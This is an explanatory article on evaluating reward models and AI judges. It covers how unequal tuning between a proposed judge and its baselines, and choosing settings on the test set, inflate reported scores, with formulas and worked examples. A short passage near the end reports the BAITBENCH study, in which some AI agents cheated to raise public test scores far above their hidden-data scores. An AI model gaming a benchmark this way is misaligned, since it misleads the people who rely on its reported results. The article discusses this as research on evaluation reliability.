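# Unequal tuning between proposed judges and baselines in reward model evaluation

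## What is compared when a new judge is tested

A reward model is trained on preference data (records of which response people preferred) to score new responses. An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades responses in text. Developers use both to provide the training signal for other language models, to pick the best of several sampled answers (best-of-N), and to rank chatbots in place of human raters. Researchers therefore evaluate these evaluators too, which is called meta-evaluation. Someone who introduces a new reward model or AI judge (the proposed judge) tests it alongside existing models and methods (the baselines) on responses with trusted labels, and reports the scores in a table.

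The proposed judge usually scores highest in the results table. Its developers may have tried a dozen prompts, several mixtures of training data and many checkpoints (saved states of a model during training). The baselines may have run on default settings, or their scores may come from older papers. In that case, the new judge's lead reflects both its quality and the extra work put into tuning it.

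### From a response to a verdict

The scalar reward model is still the default design, according to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its last internal state into one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. They train it on pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

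$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \quad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the pairs, where $y_c$ is the response people chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. As Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability. A score of 4.5 therefore means nothing by itself. The scores are enough to pick the better of two responses, but a yes-or-no answer such as "unsafe" also needs a decision threshold, which has to be chosen separately because training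 does not supply one.

A process reward model gives each step $i$ of a solution a probability $p_i$ that the step is right, given the problem and the earlier steps. Training compares $p_i$ with a label of 1 or 0, which comes from human annotators or from a program that continues the solution many times from that step and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. To judge the whole solution, the user must combine the step scores, for example by taking their mean or minimum. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the mean is 0.775 and the minimum is 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts the solution under the mean but rejects it under the minimum.

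A prompted judge needs no extra training. The user gives a general language model some instructions, the question and two responses, and asks it to end with a fixed label for "A", "B" or "tie", which a program extracts. Some users instead ask for a separate rating of each response. A fine-tuned judge works the same way after extra training on human preferences or on a stronger model's verdicts, and it is designed for the prompt format used in that training.

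Many papers call both kinds of AI judge "generative reward models", particularly when their verdicts are used in training. Some leading developers have moved toward such models. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* lists DeepSeek-V4, which replaced scalar reward models with a generative one that works from written criteria, and Kimi K3, whose judge ranks candidate responses through a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

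### The tests

Six benchmarks recur in this literature. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench. Each of its items has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the items cover chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. In its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most items have one right response and three wrong ones. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sampled GPT-4o repeatedly on hard questions with checkable answers and paired a correct response with an incorrect one, so that style gives little indication of which is correct.

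*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents every chosen and rejected response in three styles, from terse to long and formatted, and compares all nine combinations. In the "hard" combinations, the wrong answer has the fancier style. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) present Preference Proxy Evaluations, which combines votes from the public website Chatbot Arena with sets of 32 responses, each set written by one model for one checkable question. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can identify the earliest wrong step in a mathematical solution, or state that there is none.

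| Benchmark | Size | Score | What guessing earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 items in four main sections | Accuracy on pairs | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Accuracy at picking one of four, with a separate rule for its "Ties" section | 25% outside "Ties" |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs, plus 270 built from another model's responses | Accuracy on pairs, with AI judges seeing both orders | 50% for reward models |
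| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine pairings each | Accuracy, split into easy, normal and hard | 50% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 16,038 human-labelled pairs; 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | Twelve metrics, among them accuracy on pairs and best-of-N performance | 50% on pairs |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions | F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions | No fixed level; always answering "no error" earns 0 |

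Chance level on JudgeBench differs between AI judges and reward models. AI judges often favour whichever response comes first, so Tan and colleagues show them each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that flips a coin each time is therefore right on only 25% of pairs, and one that always picks the first response scores zero. Reward models score each response separately, so order doesn't affect them and random guessing gets 50%. Tan and colleagues describe most of their fine-tuned judges, which score between 13% and 40%, as well below the random baseline, but only PandaLM is well below the 25% expected from coin flips.

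Other papers use different scoring rules. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test on legal questions, also shows both orders but averages the two results, so a judge that always picks the first response scores 50% instead of zero. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-way item of RewardBench 2 into three two-way comparisons, so random guessing scores 50% instead of the 25% it would score under Malik and colleagues' method. As a result, a score copied from one paper into another's table can measure something different from the scores beside it, even when the benchmark name is the same.

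### What each side can tune

A configuration is one full set of choices for a judge, and a tuning budget is the number of configurations someone tried for one side of the comparison and the resources spent trying them. Some of the choices are about training: the base model, the training data, the number of epochs (passes through that data) and the checkpoint to keep. None of these has an obvious right value. Lambert says reward models are usually trained for one epoch to avoid overfitting, yet eight of the eighteen best configurations that Malik and colleagues trained used two. Anyone who downloads a released model as a baseline inherits all of these choices from its makers.

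The remaining choices come at the moment of use, and they apply to baselines as much as to the proposed judge:

- The prompt. GPT-4o scores 50.86% on JudgeBench with a prompt that asks only for a label, and 56.57% with one that tells it to answer the question itself first.
- The output format. Malik and colleagues had general language models either pick the best of four responses or rate each one separately, and reported whichever worked better for each model.
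- Order averaging, meaning whether the judge sees both orders and how the two verdicts combine.
- The number of samples. In the main ProcessBench results, open models get a majority vote over eight answers and GPT-4o gets one.
- The threshold. Zheng and colleagues gave two of the process reward models the cut-off that did best on one of the benchmark's own four parts.
- The treatment of ties. Frick and colleagues leave out of their accuracy figure the pairs on which the human voter declared a tie. On JudgeBench, PandaLM answered "tie" in 479 of 700 trials, and a pair on which it did so twice counted as wrong.

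These examples come from people building benchmarks, who were not mainly trying to promote one of the judges they tested. They still treated the judges unevenly, partly because different kinds of judge have different settings to tune. A scalar reward model has no prompt to improve, and a general language model used without further training has no checkpoint to choose. *LegalRewardBench* gives every general model the same standard prompt and every fine-tuned judge its native template. This rule is sensible, but it means the fine-tuned judges run with wording they were trained for, while the general models run with wording that nobody fitted to them.

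### A claim about a product and a claim about a method

Whether unequal tuning matters depends on the claim being made. "This released model scores higher as it stands" is a claim about a product. Testing it requires running both systems as a user would receive them, under the same scoring rule, on test data that wasn't used to choose their settings. Unequal tuning doesn't undermine this claim, because a user of the proposed judge also gets whatever made it win, such as a newer base model and a carefully chosen prompt.

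"This training method is better" is a causal claim. It means that a baseline with the same base model, data and amount of tuning would still have scored lower. Only a matched comparison can show that.

Readers easily move from the first claim to the second, and sometimes they have good reason to want the second. Malik and colleagues found that high-scoring reward models often worked poorly in reinforcement learning when they came from a different base model than the model being trained. They advise using a top reward model's recipe rather than its checkpoint. This is reasonable, but a leaderboard ranks checkpoints, so anyone who follows the advice is trusting that the model ranked highly because of its recipe and not some other advantage.

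*Skill-RM* (2026), which packages evaluation criteria as a "skill" for a general language model, makes both kinds of comparison. It reports an average of 86.2 on three benchmarks with a 27-billion-parameter model, while the best scalar reward model in the same table, with 8 billion parameters, averages 85.6. This is a fair comparison of two products, but it doesn't show that the skill caused the 0.6-point difference, because the base models differ in size and family. The paper tests the skill's effect in separate experiments that use the same underlying model on both sides.

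Comparing a fine-tuned judge with its own base model may still not show how much the fine-tuning helped, because the prompts can differ. Tan and colleagues compared two fine-tuned judges from the developer Skywork with the Llama 3.1 models they were built on. The fine-tuned versions led by 12.57 points at 8 billion parameters and by 5.14 at 70 billion. But the Llama models ran under the prompt that asks for an answer first, while the Skywork judges used their own template. Changing only the prompt moved GPT-4o's score by 5.71 points on the same pairs. These results don't show how much it would have moved Llama's, but the gain at 8 billion looks too large to come from the prompt alone, while the gain at 70 billion may not be.

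### An invented results table

Suppose a paper proposes judge P, a fine-tuned judge that writes a critique before its verdict, and tests it on 1,000 pairs. All names and numbers in this example are made up.

| Row | Base model | Training data | Checkpoints tried | Prompts tried | Model runs per pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, the proposed judge | X | 100,000 pairs | 8 | 12 | 10 | 84% |
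| X as a prompted judge | X | None added | None | 1, the default | 1 | 72% |
| R, a released reward model | An older one | 40,000 other pairs | Unknown | Not applicable | 2 | 80% |
| Q, an older judge | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 69%, copied from its paper |
| S, a scalar reward model by P's makers | X | The same 100,000 pairs | 8 | Not applicable | 2 | 83% |

P judges each pair ten times, five times in each order, and takes the majority vote. Its developers chose the prompt and checkpoint using a validation set, which is labelled data kept separate from the test set. If they had used the 1,000 test pairs to choose, the 84% itself would be too high.

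Comparing P with R supports a claim about a product. Somebody choosing between the two downloads learns that P is four points more accurate on this test, but needs ten written judgements per pair where R needs two quick scorings. The comparison doesn't explain the four-point difference, since the base model and the data differ and nobody knows how much tuning R's makers did.

P and X share a base model, but comparing them doesn't yet isolate the effect of the training, because P's twelve-point lead also reflects a better prompt and a vote over ten runs. Suppose X gets the same search over twelve prompts and the same ten runs, and its score rises from 72% to 78%. The training then accounts for the remaining six points. The 72% was also a poor guide for a buyer, since anyone could have written X a better prompt in an afternoon.

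Q's row supports neither claim until somebody reruns Q under the same rule. Lambert reports that most evaluations of current language models have a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points even when the setup stays fixed, and that a different prompt or sampling setting can shift scores by more. The fifteen-point gap between P and Q might well remain after a rerun, but we can't tell from the copied number.

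The comparison with S comes closest to testing whether writing a critique beats giving a bare score, because S shares P's base model, data and number of checkpoints. P leads S by one point, or ten pairs in a thousand, but it still has the advantage of its twelve prompts and its vote. If P dropped to 81% with a single run per pair, it would still beat R but would lose to S.

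## How choosing settings on the test set inflates a score

Suppose a developer tries twenty prompts for a judge on a benchmark, keeps the one with the highest score and reports that score. This is test-set selection, because the developer chooses the prompt and measures it on the same data. The reported score will usually exceed the average of the twenty, for two reasons. Some prompts are better, and their advantage carries over to new items. Others happen to suit the items in the benchmark, and that advantage disappears on new data. Testing the chosen prompt on a fresh test set removes the gain from luck but keeps the real gain, so the comparison is still uneven if the baseline was run with only one default prompt.

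### The luck in a best score

Start with twenty configurations that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%. True accuracy here means the share of verdicts a judge would get right on an unlimited supply of similar items. On a benchmark of $n$ items, the measured accuracy varies around the true accuracy $p$ with a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a judge with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error on JudgeBench's main set of 350 pairs is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 350} = 0.0245$, or about 2.4 points. The measured score will be within 2.4 points of 70% roughly two times in three.

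One configuration's score is as likely to be lucky as unlucky, but a developer who runs twenty and keeps the highest score discards the unlucky ones. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of $k$ scores averages $p + m_k \cdot SE$, where $m_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For $k = 20$, $m_k$ is about 1.87, so the highest score is about 4.6 points too high on average. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the developer would report an average of 74.6%.

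Twenty prompts for the same model don't make independent errors, though, because an item that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the others. Split each configuration's error into a part that all twenty share and a part of its own. If the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of $\rho$, the shared part has variance $\rho \cdot SE^2$ and the individual part has variance $(1-\rho) \cdot SE^2$. The shared part moves all the scores up or down together, so it has no influence on which one wins. Picking the winner exploits only the individual part:

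$$E[\text{best score}] = p + m_k \cdot SE \cdot \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the square root is 0.45 and the excess falls from 4.6 points to about 2. The table gives the expected excess, in points, for the 350 items of JudgeBench and the 1,865 items of RewardBench 2, again assuming a true accuracy of 70%.

| Configurations tried | 350 items, independent errors | 350 items, correlation 0.8 | 1,865 items, independent errors | 1,865 items, correlation 0.8 |
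|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of configurations tried. Going from 20 to 100 increases it by only about a third, while moving from the smaller benchmark to the larger one cuts it by more than half.

The correlation between configurations' errors matters about as much as the benchmark's size, and anyone who keeps the verdicts on individual items can estimate it. If two configurations are each right on 70% of 350 items and their errors are independent, exactly one of them would be right on 42% of the items, or 147. At a correlation of 0.8, that falls to 8.4%, or about 29 items. Two wordings of a prompt for one model are probably closer to the 0.8 case, while two training runs with different data may be closer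 to independence.

### Gains that carry over to new data

In practice, some configurations are better than others. Suppose the true accuracies of the twenty have a standard deviation of 2 points around an average of 70%. With the same 350 items and correlation of 0.8, each configuration's individual noise has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The variance of scores across configurations is then $4 + 1.2 = 5.2$, and the best of the twenty scores about 74.3% on average. Of its 4.3-point lead over the average configuration, $4/5.2$, or 3.3 points, is real and the other point is luck. On new items, the winning configuration would score about 73.3%.

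A baseline in the same table has the same average accuracy of 70% and would gain as much from tuning, but it was run only once, with an ordinary configuration. The new judge appears to lead it by 4.3 points. If the judge's developer had chosen the prompt on a separate validation set of the same size, the lead would be 3.3 points. If the baseline had also been given twenty tries, there would be no lead. A separate validation set, the usual remedy for overfitting, would therefore have removed less than a quarter of the lead.

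That split depends heavily on the 2-point spread, which is made up. With a spread of half a point, the best score would exceed the average by 2.2 points, and 1.9 of those would be luck. In a real comparison, whether luck or better settings contribute more depends on how much a judge's true accuracy varies with its settings.

*Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2023) lists 41 experimental design choices that can lead to false conclusions. Two of them can occur without any misuse of a test set: selective tuning, where researchers tune their favoured method and neglect the baselines, and unequal computing budgets.

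### The expected best score for a given number of tries

A paper can show how much of its result came from searching if its authors recorded the scores of the configurations they rejected. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a formula for this. Suppose a developer draws $B$ configurations at random and records a validation score for each. The expected best score from only $n$ tries is

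$$\hat{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v \left( \hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n \right)$$

where $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of the $B$ recorded scores that are at or below $v$. The best of $n$ independent tries is at or below $v$ only if all $n$ of them are, which explains the power of $n$. Subtracting the second term leaves the probability that the best score is exactly $v$.

Suppose the five recorded scores are 66, 68, 70, 71 and 75. For one try, the formula gives their mean, 70. For two tries, the best score is 75 with probability $1 - (4/5)^2 = 0.36$, and weighting each of the five scores by its probability of being the best gives 71.7. For five tries, the formula gives 73.6. A reader can then compare 70, instead of 75, with the score of a baseline that had one try.

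The last figure is below 75, even though the developer found a 75 in five tries, because the formula treats each try as a fresh draw from the recorded list, and five draws can miss the best entry. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this makes the estimate too low on average whenever $n$ is above one and the scores vary. Their replacement averages the maximum over every set of $n$ different recorded scores, which gives 72.1 for two tries and 75 for five. In their simulations, where the true values were known, the original formula with 25 recorded trials ranked the wrong one of two neural networks first for budgets of 20 to 25 tries. With 50 recorded trials and a budget of 20, standard 95% bootstrap confidence intervals, which resample the recorded scores, covered the true value only 70% of the time. The curve is most useful for budgets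 well below the number of configurations actually run.

Dodge and colleagues used their formula to show that the winner can depend on the budget. When classifying the sentiment of film reviews, logistic regression (a simple statistical model) had the higher expected accuracy for up to ten tries, and a neural network overtook it after that. They also re-examined the paper that introduced the SciTail dataset and a new model, DGEM, which beat three baselines. They estimated that the simplest baseline would need 2 random tries to reach its published score and that DGEM would need 20. With a large budget, every model scored well above its published figure, and the top model changed with the budget. The estimates of 2 and 20 are rough, because the SciTail paper gave no details of its search and Dodge and colleagues had to guess sensible ranges for the settings. Still, the difference is in the direction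 you would expect if developers work hardest on their own model.

If the side with the larger tuning budget wins, the method or the budget could be responsible. A win for the side with the smaller budget is stronger evidence for its method, because giving it a bigger budget wouldn't change the conclusion. For example, a proposed judge has passed a hard test if it beats a heavily tuned baseline after two tries.

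A comparison may be unfair even when each model gets the same number of tries. Gundersen and colleagues define a fair comparison as one that gives every model the same tuning and computing resources. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple rule can achieve fairness, because past experience has already narrowed the settings worth trying for popular models. Ten prompts from someone who has worked with a model for a year are more useful than ten from a newcomer. The formula also applies only to configurations drawn at random, and a person who rewrites a prompt after reading the mistakes it led to isn't drawing at random.

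### The standard error for two judges on the same items

So far the standard errors have concerned single scores. A results table invites a comparison of two scores, and when both judges saw the same items, the right standard error comes from the items on which exactly one of them was right. Let $b$ be the number that only the new judge got right and $c$ the number that only the baseline got right. Give each item a value of $+1$, $-1$ or $0$ accordingly. The lead is the mean of these values, $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

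$$SE_{\text{lead}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that out of 350 items, only the new judge is right on 44 and only the baseline is right on 26. On the other 280, both are right or both are wrong. The new judge leads by $18/350$, or 5.1 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{70 - 0.93}/350$, or 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 9.8 points, which narrowly excludes zero.

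A reader who saw only the two accuracies, say 70% and 75.1%, would have to treat them as independent. The standard error of the difference would then be 3.4 points, so the reader couldn't rule out that the 5.1-point lead was noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends that papers publish the paired differences and their standard errors alongside the scores. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing and averaging several answers per question can together reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

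All of these formulas treat items as independent. For example, RM-Bench makes nine comparisons per prompt, and treating the 11,943 comparisons from its 1,327 prompts as independent would make the standard error much too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives versions of the formulas for items clustered like this. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

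The paired standard error also doesn't account for selection. If the new judge's 5.1-point lead came from the best of twenty configurations, chosen on the same 350 items, about 2 points of it may be luck, according to the table above. This estimate assumes equally good configurations with a correlation of 0.8. If they differ in quality, the luck is smaller. The remaining lead of about 3 points, with a standard error of 2.4, no longer rules out a tie.

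### Using one test set again and again

The calculations above apply to a developer who writes down all twenty configurations before scoring any of them. Most people look at the first score before they write the second prompt. Statisticians call this adaptive use of the data, and it can inflate a score much faster because each new configuration can build on information about the test labels from the earlier scores.

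*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case. An attacker submits random guesses for a set of yes-or-no labels, keeps every guess that scores at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Each kept guess agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 100 random guesses on 350 items, the best single guess would score about 57% and the vote about 62%, although the vote's true accuracy is still 50%. With $k$ submissions on $n$ items, the inflation grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with only $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ for guesses fixed in advance.

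Theorists have proposed two defences that limit how much researchers can learn from a score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes Thresholdout, a program that controls researchers' access to a holdout set (labelled data kept back for testing). When a model's training and holdout scores roughly agree, the program returns the training score, which tells researchers almost nothing about the holdout set. When the scores differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The program stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores.

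Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method that publishes a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Small lucky gains go unreported, so nobody can build on them. One version uses the standard error of the paired difference to set the margin, so it doesn't have to be chosen in advance. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most of the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, however the competitors choose their submissions. For $k = 100$ submissions and $n = 350$ items, this is 0.31 before any constants, so the guarantee is almost worthless for a benchmark of JudgeBench's size. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

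The Ladder offers an explanation for why ordinary research might be safer than the theory suggests. If researchers only check whether their latest model clearly beats the best one so far, and ignore smaller changes in score, they are in effect following the Ladder algorithm.

### What happened to heavily reused test sets

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested for this inflation directly. Researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues collected new test images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of old and new models on them. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

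A drop like this can come from overfitting to the old images or from harder new ones. To tell these apart, they looked at which models lost most. Overfitting should hurt the later, higher-scoring models, since those came after more years of tuning on the same images. The opposite happened. The new scores followed the old ones closely along a straight line:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } acc_{new} = 1.69 \cdot acc_{old} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } acc_{new} = 1.11 \cdot acc_{old} - 20.2$$

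In "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?", each point gained on the old images corresponded to 1.69 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, and the ranking of models barely changed. The paper concludes that the new images were somewhat harder. As evidence, it reports results on three ImageNet test sets built from the same pool of photographs, with different rules for how many human labellers had to agree on an image. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. The paper could not rule out that reuse of the old test sets had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

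Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), avoided the problem of harder images by using 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, which usually splits each test set at random. Competitors see their score on the public part after each submission, and the private part decides the winner. The largest competition drew 35,247 submissions. Public and private scores still agreed closely, and where the top submissions showed signs of overfitting, the effect was typically under one point of accuracy. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps. One of those had not split its data at random, and the other four had very small test sets or, in one case, data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a test set of at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

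Some later work is slightly less reassuring. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on Kaggle tasks, reports that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboard, and uses the private one for that reason. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that public and private scores generally move together, but with considerable variance.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers another explanation for the good results. When models make mostly the same mistakes, choosing the one with the best test score gains little from luck. The correlation $\rho$ accounts for this in the formula for the best score.

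Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, has since written a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026). In his summary for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks rank models reliably, but that absolute scores don't carry over even between similar datasets. One of his examples is *ImageNot* (2024), which retrained well-known image models on a deliberately different dataset and found the same ranking. He doesn't treat this as a guarantee, and writes that researchers neglected the theory of benchmarks and "got away with it mostly by sheer luck".

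This evidence covers only gains from luck. A real gain from tuning also appears on the new images and in the private Kaggle scores, so a stable ranking can't show that both sides got equal tuning effort.

### Whether judge benchmarks share that luck

JudgeBench has 350 pairs and RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, far fewer than the suggested 10,000. With 10,000 items, the highest score among twenty equally good configurations would exceed their true accuracy by 0.9 points if their errors were independent and by 0.4 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. On JudgeBench, the excess would be more than five times as large.

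Stable rankings also help less when the scores are close. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83%, and a ranking over that range can stay stable despite a lot of noise. At the top, a model that scored 82.9% on the old images fell slightly behind one that scored 82.5%, though both scored 72.2% on the new images when rounded to one decimal. Similarly, in a Kaggle competition with 8,400 private test items, Blum and Hardt could distinguish the top submission from only two of the other nine in the top ten after correcting for multiple comparisons. Much of the argument over new judges is about leads of a point or two on fewer than 8,400 items.

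The number of possible answers may also matter. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* cites evidence that having more answer classes reduces overfitting. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a pairwise judge benchmark has two. But the Kaggle study included 40 competitions scored by AUC, a measure normally used for two-class problems, and those also showed little sign of overfitting. The number of classes is therefore a weaker reason for concern than test set size.

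Different prompts for the same model probably agree on most items, so choosing the best one on the test set inflates the score only slightly. If a developer tries five prompts whose results correlate at 0.8, the expected excess on JudgeBench is 1.3 points, which is too small to explain a 10-point lead.

The main reason for doubt is that nearly everyone in the image and Kaggle contests tuned on the same test data. If that inflated all scores by a similar amount, it would not have changed the ranking. In a judge paper, tuning can change the ranking, because the authors may choose their own judge's configuration on the benchmark but run each baseline only once. The Kaggle data contain a hint of this effect. In the four largest accuracy competitions, teams' first submissions, which had the least chance to adapt to the public scores, came closest to the pattern expected from chance alone, and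 the top tenth of submissions deviated most from it. The gaps were small in points, but most of those test sets were much larger than any judge benchmark.

Automated tuning could weaken the old pattern further. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had seven AI agents try to raise a public test score on tasks with planted shortcuts. In one task the labels were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50% except by chance. AI judges classed about 16% of the results on this task as cheating, and in those runs the median gap between the public score and the score on hidden data was 25 points, compared with half a point in the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, which partly explains the size of the contrast, and the tasks were designed to tempt agents to cheat. Still, a person who tries a dozen prompts is unlikely to gain 25 points by luck, while an agent that can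 query the test set for hours has many more ways to gain that much.

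## Experiments that vary a judge's settings or a reward model's recipe

The worked example in the previous section assumed that the true accuracies of twenty ordinary configurations of a judge have a standard deviation of 2 points. Several teams have measured how much a judge's settings or a reward model's training recipe matter by changing them while holding other things fixed.

### A search over 4,480 prompted judges

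Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, searched a space of 4,480 judge configurations without training any models. Each configuration combined one of seven open-weight models (from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families), one of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), one of 80 prompts, and a choice between showing the responses in one order or averaging over both.

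The 80 prompts combine five output formats with four yes-or-no choices. Depending on the format, the judge gives a letter for the better response, a grade on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", a score from 0 to 10 for each response, a single number between 0 and 1, or scores on five criteria. The yes-or-no choices are whether the prompt includes a worked example, asks for the judge's own answer to the question, asks for an explanation, and requires the output in JSON.

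They scored each judge by how often its verdict matched a human vote in the LMSys dataset from Chatbot Arena. Voters could declare a tie, so random guessing scores about 33%, and 50% is respectable. They kept 6,548 specific and fairly demanding prompts from the full dataset and split them at random into 3,548 for validation and 3,000 for testing.

The search had three stages. All 4,480 configurations judged 400 validation items, the best 1,200 configurations then judged 1,200 items, and the best 400 of those judged all 3,548 items. Selection was based on both agreement with the voters and running cost, so a cheap judge could advance with a lower score. The search took about 4.65 million judgements and cost an estimated $2,100.

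Salinas and colleagues estimate that testing the same number of judge configurations by the usual method would have cost over $2 million. In that method, each judge grades the answers of 20 chatbots to several hundred prompts, and the researcher checks whether the resulting ranking matches the human one. With 6,500 judgements, Qwen2.5 models of 32 and 72 billion parameters had rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.88, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07, so the measure was too noisy to separate them. Their direct agreement with voters was 48% and 50%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Most of the saving came from switching to direct agreement, and dropping weak configurations early cut the remaining cost to about a third.

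One model accounts for 640 of the 4,480 configurations, so at the same average price, a full search for a single prompted baseline would cost about $300. This matters because cost is the obvious excuse for leaving baselines on their default settings.

### Which settings mattered

To find out which choices helped, Salinas and colleagues counted how often each one appeared among the 100 configurations with the highest agreement in the first stage. They did this separately for models below and above 10 billion parameters. The choice of model mattered most, followed closely by the output format, and scoring each response from 0 to 10 worked best. Averaging over both orders helped, while higher temperatures hurt. A worked example helped only the larger models, and JSON made little difference.

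Asking the judge for an explanation, or for its own answer, made agreement worse, but GPT-4o did better on JudgeBench when told to answer the question first. The results probably differ because a judge on JudgeBench has to pick the correct response, so working out the answer helps, whereas many LMSys votes record which response a person liked. If so, no single prompt is a fair default for every benchmark, and a baseline that keeps its prompt from one test may be at a disadvantage on another.

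Giving the baseline the new judge's prompt doesn't fully solve this either. Prompts that worked well for one large model tended to work well for the other large models, and the same was true among small models, but the two groups did best with different prompts. A prompt developed on a 70-billion-parameter judge may therefore put an 8-billion-parameter baseline at a disadvantage.

The counts show the direction of each effect but not its size in points. Each configuration's score also comes from just 400 items and has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so some of the top 100 got there by luck. Salinas and colleagues report that a fixed model's performance varies widely, but they show this in scatter plots and don't give a number for it.

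### How the tuned judges compared with others

From the final stage, they picked the judge with the best validation score in each of three size classes and tested these judges on data not used to choose them. The table shows agreement with human labels on two test sets. PandaLM and JudgeLM are fine-tuned judges, and PandaLM comes with its own test set. Arena-Hard is a benchmark, and they ran its judging prompt with GPT-4o mini.

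| Judge | PandaLM test set | LMSys test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 33% |
| Always picks the longer response | 60% | 42% |
| PandaLM-7B | 62% | 38% |
| PandaLM-70B | 67% | Not reported |
| JudgeLM-7B | Not reported | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | Not reported |
| Arena-Hard prompt | Not reported | 50% |
| Tuned, below 10 billion parameters | 67% | 45% |
| Tuned, below 32 billion | 78% | 47% |
| Tuned, up to 72 billion | 76% | 49% |

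On PandaLM's test set, the best tuned judge beats the fine-tuned PandaLM-70B by 11 points without any training, and even the smallest tuned judge matches it. But the competing judges had no comparable search. The tuned judges also use newer models than PandaLM does, and the comparison doesn't include those same models with an ordinary prompt. The 11-point lead is therefore good evidence about which judge to use on such data, but much weaker evidence about how much the search contributed.

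The gains over Arena-Hard disappear on LMSys, where the largest tuned judge scores 49% and the Arena-Hard prompt 50%, each with a standard error of about one point. The tuned judge costs $0.48 per thousand judgements, and the Arena-Hard prompt costs $1.20. PandaLM-7B does worse than always picking the longer response. Salinas and colleagues attribute this to the prompts being longer and more complex than those it was trained on.

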